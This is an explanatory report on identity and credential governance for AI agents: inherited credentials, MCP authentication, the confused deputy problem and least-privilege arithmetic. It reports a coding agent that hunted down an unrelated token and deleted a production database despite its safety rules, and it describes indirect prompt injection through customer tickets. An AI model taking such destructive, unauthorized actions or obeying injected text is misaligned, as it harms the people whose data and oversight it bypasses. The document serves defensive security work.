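# AI agents and non-human identity governance: inherited credentials, credential theft by prompt injection, and audit attribution

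## Non-human identities and what changes when the account belongs to an AI agent

A non-human identity is an account or other identity, with its credentials, that software uses to access systems. Programs needed such accounts long before they were connected to language models. For example, a backup job signs in to a file server, and a web shop signs in to a payment service, without a person at the keyboard. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites an industry analysis of 27 million non-human identities, in which they outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. The ratio depends on what one counts, since a single program can hold a dozen keys, but most large organizations now have too many software accounts for anyone to list from memory.

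AI agents are the newest holders of such accounts. In these programs, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Organizations mostly govern agents' accounts, where they govern them at all, by rules written for programs whose behaviour a developer settled in advance. Those rules suit agents less well. Agents often use credentials issued to a person or another program, and text written by strangers can lead an agent to expose or misuse those credentials. When something goes wrong, the logs may not show whether a human or an agent did it.

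### One request to a database

Suppose a developer named Dana has written a script that runs at 2 a.m. every day. It reads the orders table in a company database, adds up the previous day's sales and emails the total to the sales team. Before the database returns any data, it has to identify the caller and check what it is allowed to do.

The first step is identification, in which the script's request includes an account name, `order-report`, as a claim about who is calling. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an identifier as a data object associated with "a single, unique entity" in a given context. So if two programs share one account name, the name no longer identifies a single program.

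Authentication means checking the proof of a claimed identity. Here the database compares the password the script sends with the one on record. NIST's glossary defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the term covers both Dana signing in on her laptop and her script signing in by itself.

Authorization is the decision about what the caller may do. The database looks up `order-report` and finds that it may read the orders table but not change it, and may not open the payroll table. This set of permitted actions and data is called the scope. In larger systems, one component, such as a gateway, intercepts the request, and a separate service decides whether to allow it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, recommends this split because it gives security staff one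 place to apply rules about agents.

The last step is audit. The database logs the time, the account, the table and the outcome. Audit attribution is the link from that log entry to the identity or identities behind the action, and here it is weaker than it looks. The database received only an account name and a matching password, so anyone reading the log can conclude that Dana's script made the request only because nothing else uses the account. If a colleague copies the password into a second script, or a thief steals it, every step still works as designed, but a reader of the log would wrongly attribute the new requests to Dana's script.

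### What each credential proves

`order-report` is a *service account*, an account made for a program rather than a person. The account is only a name with permissions attached, so the program must also present a credential, which is whatever a system accepts as proof of who is calling. Some credentials are much stronger proof than others.

An *API key* is a long secret string that a service gives to a customer and requires with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program can make of another.) The key proves only that the caller has the string. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on identity for agents, notes that any person or service with access to the key can call the API. It also criticizes API keys for giving broad access to a service, with no way to set finer limits on what the caller does there.

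A *bearer token* works for anyone who holds it, with no further proof of identity. The technical standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), specifies that the holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key. Unlike a plain API key, a token can carry a scope and an expiry time, so a thief can do less with a narrowly scoped token that expires in an hour.

Many bearer tokens come out of an *OAuth grant*. OAuth is the common standard by which a user or organization grants an application limited access through tokens. Say Dana wants a scheduling application to read her work calendar:

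1. The application sends her browser to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. She signs in there and sees the scope that the application has requested, which might be reading the calendar without changing it.
3. She approves, and the server issues the application an access token.
4. The application presents the token to the calendar service, which checks it and returns her appointments.

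Dana's password never reaches the application. The token proves that the authorization server approved a particular application for a particular scope with Dana's consent, which is much more than an API key proves. But a bearer token does not prove that the application presenting it is the one that was approved. OAuth also lets an organization grant a program its own access, with no user involved. A companion protocol, OpenID Connect, adds an identity token with information about the user who signed in.

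A *workload identity* is an identity that a platform issues to a running program after checking where and how it runs, usually with short-lived credentials. The best-known framework is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, with its companion software SPIRE. When `order-report` starts, SPIRE would examine the process, confirm that it is the expected program on an expected machine, and issue it a signed document that expires soon and renews automatically, so nobody has to keep a password in a file. The receiving system gets good evidence of which process is calling, including its host and cloud account.

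That evidence has two limits, and both matter more for agents than for scripts. First, the checks depend on control of the machines, as South points out, so an outside company that cannot see the host has little reason to rely on them. Second, a workload identity identifies the process but does not control what it does. It "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so a genuine process can still do something nobody wanted.

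### Keeping software accounts in order

Governing non-human identities is mostly bookkeeping. Staff keep an inventory, because they can't secure an account they don't know exists. Each account has a named owner who is responsible for its existence, access and removal. Permissions follow least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs. For `order-report`, that is reading one table. Staff rotate the credentials, replacing them at intervals so that old copies stop working. They also review the account periodically to check that its access still fits its job, and remove it when the job ends.

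For people, employment drives much of this. Many companies use SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, to connect personnel records to accounts, so that access changes when somebody joins, moves department or leaves. A script has no personnel record to trigger these changes. If Dana leaves the company, the personnel system closes her account, but `order-report` keeps running every night with the password she gave it. If the sales team stops wanting the email and a colleague deletes the script, the account may remain for years with a working password and no program using it. If the company revoked only the password, somebody could later issue a new one for the account, which is one reason for South's advice to delete the identity itself in every system where it exists.

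Managing non-human credentials is not a new problem, and organizations are not very good at it. NIST describes keys and tokens left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and traces numerous substantial security incidents to the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from such exposure.

Most of the bookkeeping also rests on the unstated assumption that somebody can tell in advance what the program will do. Dana can read her script, find the one table it touches, and give it access to only that table. A year later, a reviewer can open the same file and check her reasoning.

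### Dana's agent and the loop it runs

Dana now builds a support agent that reads customer tickets, queries a database and edits a code repository, which stores a program's source code and its history. If a customer complains that an invoice shows the wrong total, the agent can look up the order, find the fault in the invoicing code and correct it. Sam, a support clerk with narrower access than Dana, uses the agent. Dana's account can access 40 repositories and 3 databases, but the task needs only one repository and one table.

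Sam is the launching human here, the person who starts the agent's task. When an agent runs on a schedule, the launching human is whoever set the schedule. Dana is the owner. She was both for `order-report`, so the two roles didn't need separate names.

The agent works in a loop, and credentials enter it at more than one point:

1. *Instruction.* Sam signs in to the agent's chat page with his own company account and asks it to find out why an invoice is wrong and fix it.
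2. *Model.* The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model Sam's request, Dana's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. If the model runs at an outside provider, the harness needs a credential for that service too, commonly an API key.
3. *Tool call.* The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it, for instance a query for one order. The model cannot open the database itself. The harness makes the request and attaches a credential, and the database then identifies, authenticates, authorizes and logs whatever identity that credential belongs to.
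4. *Result.* The rows come back, and the harness adds them to the text in front of the model.
5. *Next step.* The model reads everything so far and either requests another tool or writes an answer to Sam.

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle and stresses that an agent may fetch data and tools for the model many times before it returns a response. One sentence from Sam can therefore produce dozens of authenticated requests that he never sees.

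The credential in step 3 matters most. If the harness attaches a token that permits reading one table, a query can reach only that table, whatever the model requests. If Dana has set the agent up with her own credentials because that was quickest, a request that began with Sam can reach 40 repositories and 3 databases. The database cannot distinguish that request from Dana's own, since her credential is valid. This arrangement seems common. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right; the others run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from people.

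A careful developer keeps the credential inside the harness, where the model can't read it. The model can still get a key at step 4, if the agent opens a configuration file that contains one. The key becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model can use it in a later tool call or repeat it in an answer. Agents that run on a developer's computer under the developer's account can open many such files.

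The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. Its common format replaces much of the custom integration that tools used to need for each agent. The application Sam uses contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers. Each server offers some mix of tools (functions the model can invoke), resources (read-only data the application supplies to the model) and ready-made prompts. Dana might run one server in front of the database and another in front of the repository.

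MCP began without any authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth for the connection between client and server, but the server also has to sign in to the repository behind it. As South described the protocol in October 2025, MCP had not fully standardized that second sign-in, and builders often relied on their own solutions. A client can therefore connect to an MCP server with an OAuth token while the server connects to the repository with an old, broad API key. MCP also let any client register itself automatically with a server and receive an identifier, with no link to a real developer or company, so the identifier was very little evidence of who was calling.

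The word "agent" is also less clear in its meaning than "script". Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that can each have an identity. The model is the trained artifact, which Dana's agent may share with thousands of unrelated agents. The agent, in their narrower sense, is Dana's configuration, which consists of the standing instructions, tools and credentials. The workload is one running copy, such as the one Sam started at ten past nine. A delegated identity records what somebody has authorized the software to do for them. Dana changed the standing instructions at half past eight, but the workload identity for Sam's copy won't show that. Anyone investigating a bad edit to the invoicing code would want to know both which copy was running and that its instructions had changed.

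### Four differences, tested against the nightly script

Specialists disagree about how much of existing identity practice applies to agents. NIST's staff see mostly familiar problems at greater speed and scale, while Otsuka and colleagues want infrastructure designed from scratch. The answer depends largely on how much Dana's agent differs from `order-report`.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that programmers of conventional systems fix in code which component calls which, whereas an agent chooses its sequence of calls at run time. It gives the example of an assistant preparing a report from approved records, which it can process locally or through a hosted service. The user gets the same report either way, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party. The assistant's permission to read the records did not include permission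 to send them there, and the report does not show which route it took.

The nightly script has branches too. It may skip public holidays or try again when the database is busy. Dana can find every branch by reading the code and work out which permissions the script needs. She cannot do this for the support agent, because the files it opens and the rows it requests depend on tickets that customers have yet to write. "One repository and one table" is her judgement of what the task needs, and the agent may exceed that unless its credentials prevent it. She also learns less from testing the agent than from testing a script, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

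NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets, and that even tightly restricted ones may exploit a vulnerability or use an orphaned credential (a working key that nobody looks after any more) to widen their access. A script with a bug can also delete a dataset, but when the database refuses `order-report`, the script stops with an error or repeats the same request rather than looking for another way in. This raises a question that Booth and colleagues put to the public in February 2026: how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NCCoE's page for the resulting project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI).

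An agent takes instructions and data through the same channel. Sam's request, Dana's standing instructions, the customer's ticket and the comments in the source code all reach the model as text. If a ticket contains an instruction to send the customer list somewhere, the model has to treat it as part of a complaint and not as an order. When the model gets that wrong, the result is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in material it reads, as if its user had given them.

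`order-report` would pass this test. It could read the same sentence in an order's delivery notes every night and never act on it. Ordinary software does have a related problem: a badly written program can paste a customer's text into a database command, and the database may then execute part of that text. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for language models. Developers can label where each passage came from, but the model still has to interpret the labels along with everything else.

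Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and information that may authorize one. A customer's ticket should influence what the agent does, but it should never enlarge what the agent is allowed to do. Requests from people inside the company can also cause confusion. South notes that when a user clicks a button or submits a form, the action is a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead receive a forwarded email thread with a line of instruction on top, which leaves unclear how much of the thread the user meant to endorse. The script doesn't have this problem because Dana decided what it should act on when she wrote the code.

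An agent sometimes acts for a user and sometimes acts alone. During the day, Dana's agent answers Sam. Overnight, it might sort new tickets with no user waiting. If the company adds it to a team chat channel, it could be working for six people in the same conversation, each with a different level of access. South found no popular protocol that supports sharing an agent this way.

The script only ever acts as itself, so one service account is enough. A web application, like an agent, acts for many users and also runs its own maintenance, and OAuth exists largely to serve such applications. Their programmers decide in code which requests run on a user's authority and which on the application's own. But in an agent, the overnight sorting and Sam's request may run through the same loop with the same tools and, unless Dana arranges otherwise, the same credential.

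That choice of credential also determines what other systems can record. Under impersonation, the agent acts under a user's identity, and the receiving system can identify only the user. Under delegation, the agent acts with authority the user granted but remains identifiable as a separate party. According to South, systems currently often log a call that an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own. If Dana's agent uses Dana's credentials to edit the invoicing code at three in the morning, the repository will record the edit as Dana's.

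An agent can start other agents. Faced with a difficult fault, Dana's agent might hand the repair to a separate coding agent and carry on with the ticket. Scripts also start other programs, and on most operating systems the new program runs under the same account as the one that started it, so neither the act nor the inherited access is new. Dana wrote the line in which her script starts the email program, so she knows in advance that it will start one. She can't know in advance what her agent will start, because it decides while running whether to start helpers, how many to start and what to ask of them. It also writes their instructions in ordinary prose, which may carry over something from the ticket.

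Each handover should narrow the permissions or leave them unchanged, so that no helper can do more than the original human authorized. This is hard for the repository to check, because it would need to verify a chain from Sam to the support agent to the coding agent. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of more than one step. Checking is harder still because a helper can continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out. If Sam withdraws his request after ten minutes, the coding agent may still be editing the invoicing code with a credential that the repository accepts.

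## How agents come to hold the credentials of developers and users

An inherited credential is one that belongs to a person or another program and that an agent uses as its own. This often happens when a developer needs an agent to reach a resource such as a database and a working credential is already available. Organizations rarely adopt the practice as a policy. Agents inherit credentials by at least seven routes, which differ in how much access the agent gets. On most of them, the receiving system can't detect that an agent is calling.

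### The developer's own account

Dana first tries out her support agent on her laptop, where it runs under her user account and can open every file she can. Nobody has given the agent a credential, but it can read the ones stored in her home folder. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the usual ones: an SSH key for signing in to servers, a GitHub personal access token, a saved profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing packages to npm, the public registry of JavaScript code.

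If an agent uses a developer's GitHub token, GitHub records the developer as the caller. NIST says local agents are hard to list in a central registry because they run on people's laptops, but it expects them to persist. Many developers prefer to work on their own machines, and an agent that starts with its user's access needs almost no setup.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much such an agent could find. GitGuardian sells software that detects exposed credentials, so it benefits when the problem looks large. It analyzed secrets that Shai-Hulud 2, malware spread through npm packages, had collected from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and editor settings, so deleting one copy does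 little to protect it.

Most of the machines held ten secrets or fewer, and 5% held more than 100. All of the machines had installed an infected package and 59% were automated build servers, so this was not a sample of ordinary laptops. GitGuardian thinks the true figure for developers' machines is higher, because the malware did not search the folders where agents keep their memory. That is plausible, but GitGuardian has not measured it.

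Add-ons called *skills* get the same access. A skill combines written instructions for the model with scripts the agent can run. In many agent frameworks, those scripts run directly on the user's machine with all the privileges of the program that started them, and they need no separate permission for each credential. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace. They searched the sample for signs of credential handling, ran the suspicious skills in isolation with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

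The most common form of carelessness is printing a value to the screen to check that a script works. This is harmless in most other software, where only the person at the terminal sees the value. But an agent framework passes printed output to the model, including any key in it. This mistake accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that Chen and colleagues found in the carelessly written skills.

### Keys in configuration files and tool settings

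An agent's tools also need credentials, which are usually stored in a settings file. To connect an MCP server to the code repository, Dana edits a text file that lists the servers her agent may start. Many servers read a key from this file or from an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives when it starts. If Dana generated the key from her own repository account, the server signs in as Dana and the repository records its actions as hers.

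A developer who gives an agent a long-term API key may have no better option. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that not every service behind an MCP server supports OAuth, so many servers ask users for a long-term key instead. GitGuardian also found popular setup guides that show the key written into the server's launch command, or stored in a file that developers later save in a shared repository. Some database examples include the username and password in the database address. A developer in a hurry can get a working setup by copying the example and replacing the placeholder with a real key.

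Developers also save keys in settings files without meaning to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs an unfamiliar command, and the developer can answer "allow always". Claude Code then saves the exact text of the command, including any token in it, in a hidden settings file in the project folder. If the developer publishes the folder as an npm package, the file can be published with it. Lakera, which sells security software for AI applications, checked about 46,500 npm packages as their developers published or updated them. It found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of those files, about one in thirteen, contained credentials. The developers probably didn't know they had published the settings files.

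Scanning repositories will not find every exposed credential. According to GitGuardian, AI coding tools routinely fetch credentials from a developer's password manager while running and write them into session logs or caches. A developer who follows the standard advice and keeps every key in a password manager can still have plain-text copies on disk.

### What the counts measure

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. It monitors public commits continuously, recognizes keys from known services by their format, and uses machine learning to classify passwords and other secrets that have no fixed format. About 1.28 million of the secrets belonged to AI services, a rise of 81%. GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year, which might account for some of that rise, although it also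 reprocessed data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable.

The figure most directly related to agents is much smaller. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. Some of the others may also work, because GitGuardian cannot test keys for many services. The count also excludes private code, where people are less careful. In GitGuardian's data, 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

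Coding agents wrote some of the commits that exposed these secrets. GitGuardian reports that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the general rate over 2025. The monthly figures are more encouraging. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, roughly 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, which was about the same as for humans. (GitGuardian also says that 3.2% of these commits leaked a key over the whole year, which is hard to square with a peak of 31 per 1,000.)

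In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) studied 5,205 open-source MCP servers for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. Skverer used a language model to classify each server's credentials from its README file, so the results describe documentation rather than running systems. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%. The sample leans towards popular projects.

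Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Fudan University and Central South University, examined running servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one an opening MCP message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key.

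The two OAuth figures, 8.5% and 30%, measure different things, so they do not show growth. Skverer mostly counted the credentials a server needs to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues counted what a client needs to reach the server. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. But one, meant for a company's internal use, let anyone who could connect use the server's own access to query more than 5,000 customer and business records.

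### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent did serious damage with a key it found on disk, and no attacker was involved. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the company affected. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its database with the hosting provider Railway.

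A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, and the agent used it to delete the one that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that PocketOS could reach, which were on the same volume. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old.

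The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars for which the firms had no bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the decision. It does establish that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not prevent the deletion.

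Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, and Railway's systems accepted the request exactly as they would one from a developer's command line or an automated build. A user who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the same request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

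Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token has full control, whatever its purpose. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have blocked this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the production database.

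Crane was entitled to delete that volume, so an access review would have found nothing wrong with Crane's account. The problem was that a program with a different task could read the file containing the token and use the same authority.

### An account left over from testing

An agent may also inherit a credential that belongs to a program. Suppose Dana tests her support agent with a service account called `support-test`, which can create and delete records in all three databases because her tests create and remove fake orders. On launch day, she connects the agent to the real data without changing the account's permissions. The agent's requests are logged under `support-test`, so a reader of the log can at least tell that software made them, but the agent can also delete customers' orders.

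Schneider (2026), in *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap*, describes how this usually happens from a security practitioner's point of view. The developer means to reduce the agent's permissions later, but the agent works and the team moves on. A prototype from somebody's laptop becomes a departmental tool and then a company-wide service, keeping the same credentials. Okta's *The hidden identity crisis powering your AI agents* describes a related case, in which an agent connects through an existing application and gets that application's permissions, including any left over from an old trial. Okta sells identity software, and neither it nor Schneider reports how often this happens. The mechanism is plausible, though, because removing a permission can break a working system, while leaving it in place causes no immediate failure.

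An inherited credential can cause trouble even when its scope is right. If Dana's agent looked up orders through `order-report`, the account for her nightly script, it would have about the right access, because that account can only read the orders table. But the database log would record the agent's requests and the script's under the same name, and Dana couldn't cut off the agent without also stopping the sales report.

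### A broad OAuth grant

With an OAuth grant, the authorization server at least records which application the user approved, but users may approve more access than a task needs. When Dana connects an AI assistant to her work account, it requests permissions, such as access to her email, files and calendar. A feature may not work if she refuses some of them, so she has a reason to accept them all. The assistant can then read ten years of her email, even if she only needs it to schedule one meeting.

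The assistant now has a token that carries Dana's access within the scope she approved. The mail service can associate each request with both Dana and the application, although its logs may not keep both. NIST points out that moving to modern authorization does not by itself make permissions narrow. Schneider cites an attack from April 2026 in which, according to public reporting, intruders reached the web hosting company Vercel through a compromised AI tool to which an employee had granted broad access with an "Allow All" option.

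With MCP, a company the user has barely noticed may also hold the token. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth-based servers in detail, and 81 of them connected to another service on the user's behalf. Each of those 81 servers holds its own token for the user's account on that service. A user who connects an agent to a calendar through such a server also gives calendar access to whoever runs it.

### A shared agent on its builder's connection

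An agent can keep using its developer's connections after she publishes it for others, such as a support team. Microsoft offers this as a feature in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, when a developer adds a tool with personal credentials, the agent signs in to the connected service with those credentials no matter who is using it. Microsoft warns that this can give users more data or capabilities than they should have.

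Developers can have good reasons to let an agent use their credentials. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) describes an agent connected to ServiceNow, a system for handling internal requests. Duffy's colleagues had no ServiceNow connections of their own, and Duffy's read-only access was enough for the job. Earlier versions had offered to let the agent use its maker's connection, and Duffy had been happy to agree. That option now seemed to be gone, and the agent prompted each colleague for a connection they didn't have.

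Separate access would have required an account for every colleague on Duffy's team just to look things up, but it would have given ServiceNow a log with the right names. With the shared connection, ten people's questions all appear as Duffy's. Administrators can now prohibit the practice with a setting that blocks makers' credentials across an agent's tools. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the setting's general release date, and it is off by default.

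### A helper with its parent's token

When Dana's support agent starts a coding agent to repair the invoicing code, the coding agent needs access to the repository. The simplest method is to give it the token the support agent already has. Sometimes the coding agent starts with the token without any person or program choosing to share it, because a new program normally receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that started it, and the token may be in one of them.

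The token carries whatever access the parent had. If the parent was using Dana's own token, the helper also acts as Dana, and the repository cannot distinguish parent from helper. Schneider points out that anyone who takes control of the parent's credentials can also affect the helper's work. Ganesan proposes that a human sign a list of permitted services, actions and dates for each agent, and that a helper receive only a subset of its parent's list. The design is detailed, but Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

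### A password typed into the conversation

Finally, an agent can get a credential by asking the user for it. Suppose Sam has asked an agent to fix an invoice, and halfway through the task it reaches a system it cannot sign in to. The agent asks Sam for his password. He types it because he wants the invoice fixed and the request appears in the same window where he has been answering the agent's other questions.

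A password is about the worst credential Sam could give an agent. It has no scope, so it usually opens his whole account, and it may work until he changes it. When the agent signs in with it, the receiving system treats this as an ordinary sign-in by Sam. The password is also now in the conversation, where the model can read it and the application may store it with the rest of the chat.

MCP has a feature called *elicitation*, which lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, such as which of two accounts to use. NIST warns that a server may also use it to obtain credentials, which would allow the agent to impersonate the user. The June specification that introduced elicitation (Model Context Protocol, 2025) forbade servers to use it to request sensitive information.

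The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had completely banned servers from requesting secrets, which left them no approved way to collect a key they needed. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) replaced the ban with two modes. In form mode, the user fills in a form inside the application, and servers must not use it to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. For those they must use URL mode, which sends the user to a separate web page so the secret never passes through the MCP client. According to Vercel, the July 2026 version keeps this division.

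The separate page keeps the secret out of the model's view, but only if the server's developer follows the rule. A dishonest server can still display a form with a harmless-looking label. The rule also applies only to elicitation, so if the model asks for the password in the chat, only Sam's judgement keeps it from the agent.

### The case for inheritance, and Dana's agent

People have practical reasons for giving agents existing credentials. To give an agent its own identity, they have to ask an administrator for an account and decide what the agent may do before anyone has seen what it needs. Somebody then has to maintain the account for years, and most organizations already neglect the accounts they have. An existing key works immediately. If an old service accepts only static keys, even a conscientious developer can do only slightly better than reusing one.

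Another argument for inheritance is that an agent using Dana's credentials can reach only what she can reach, and the company already trusts her with that access. Even GitGuardian, whose business is finding misplaced credentials, counts this as one of three arrangements an organization can govern, provided the employee signs in through the company's normal system, watches the agent and answers for the result. Inheritance is a reasonable choice when Dana is at her laptop and approves each change the agent makes to her own code.

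Dana's support agent is different because Sam uses it. His requests run with her access, though the company never decided to trust him with it. The agent is a confused deputy, a program led to use its greater access on behalf of a caller who has less.

Replacing Dana's credentials with Sam's would remove the excess permissions, but Sam is a support clerk and probably can't edit the invoicing code, so the agent could no longer do its job. The agent also sorts tickets overnight, when there is no user whose credentials it could borrow.

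The argument from access would be incomplete even if Dana were the only user. Her permissions are broad partly because the company relies on her to leave most of them unused. She could edit any of 40 repositories, but she edits only the one with the fault because she knows which one it is. The agent gets her permissions without that knowledge, and it takes some of its instructions from customers' tickets. Crane's token had the same problem, since it was safe only while its one user wanted to change domain names.

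Letting an agent use a person's existing key saves time at the start, but that time is lost if something goes wrong. Suppose the agent makes a bad edit and Dana, whose key it uses, wants to stop it at once. According to *Your agents are using your credentials, and that is the problem*, by DataRobot, a company that sells software for running agents, she has to replace her own key, which locks her out and breaks every other program that uses it. A separate account for the agent would have taken longer to arrange, but she could have switched it off in a minute and kept working.

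| Route | What the agent gets | Whose access it carries | What the receiving system sees | Why people choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's local account | Every file and saved sign-in the developer can open | The developer's | The developer | No setup; developers like to work locally |
| Keys in configuration files, environment variables and tool settings | A static key or token, often long-lived | That of whoever created the key | The key's owner | Setup guides show it; some services offer nothing better |
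| Service account reused from testing | The test account's password or key | The test account's, often broad | The service account, with no sign of which program used it | It already works, and narrowing it might break something |
| Broad OAuth grant | A token with a wide scope | The consenting user's, within that scope | The user and the approved application, if the service logs both | One click, and every feature works |
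| Shared agent on its builder's connection | Use of the builder's signed-in connection | The builder's, whoever is asking | The builder | Colleagues need no accounts of their own |
| Helper given its parent's token | A copy of the parent's token | The parent's, or that of the person the parent borrowed from | The same identity as for the parent | Simple, and sometimes automatic |
| Password typed on request | The password itself | The user's, usually the whole account | An ordinary sign-in by the user | The task has stalled and the user wants it finished |

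## When an agent can do more than the person asking it

Sam can't open the payroll table, but he can ask an agent that can. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which existed long before language models. The term comes from a story about a compiler.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it permission to write to the system directory where it kept them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission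 for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the new permission. The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in the system directory, because some users may have a right to write there. Refusing only the billing file by name would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected.

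The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

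Dana's agent is a harder case than the compiler because it chooses what to open, whereas the compiler wrote only to its statistics file and the file the user named. If Sam asks why a colleague's expenses went to the wrong bank account, the agent may open the payroll table because it looks relevant. Sam needn't intend any harm or know that the table exists.

### The access rule, with numbers

Let *U* be the permissions of the user making a request, *A* the permissions of the credential the agent uses, and *T* the permissions the task needs. With an inherited credential, the receiving system checks only that credential, so the effective access is *A*. If a system checks all three sets, the effective access is *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*, the permissions they share.

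A permission here means one action on one resource. Suppose Dana's 3 databases hold 60 tables, and she can read and change every table and all 40 repositories. She then has 2 × (60 + 40) = 200 permissions. Sam has five, each for reading one table. Fixing the invoice takes three: reading the orders table, reading the invoicing code and editing the invoicing code.

If the agent uses Dana's credential, Sam's request runs with all 200 permissions, 197 more than the task needs. Dana could instead give the agent its own account, which can read ten tables and read and edit three repositories. *A* then falls to 16 and the agent can no longer access payroll, but Sam can still get it to change code that he can't change himself.

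The other two checks restrict the agent further. Four of Sam's five tables are among the agent's ten, so *U* ∩ *A* contains four permissions. Only one of those, reading the orders table, is also in *T*. The agent can tell Sam what the total should have been, but it can't access the faulty code. If Dana starts the repair herself, *U* becomes her 200 permissions, and the intersection of all three sets contains exactly the three permissions the task needs.

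| Arrangement | Effective permissions | Can the agent open payroll? | Can it fix the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's credential, request from Sam | *A* = 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's own account, no check on Sam | *A* = 16 | No | Yes |
| Own account, all checks, request from Sam | *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* = 1 | No | No |
| Own account, all checks, request from Dana | *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* = 3 | No | Yes |

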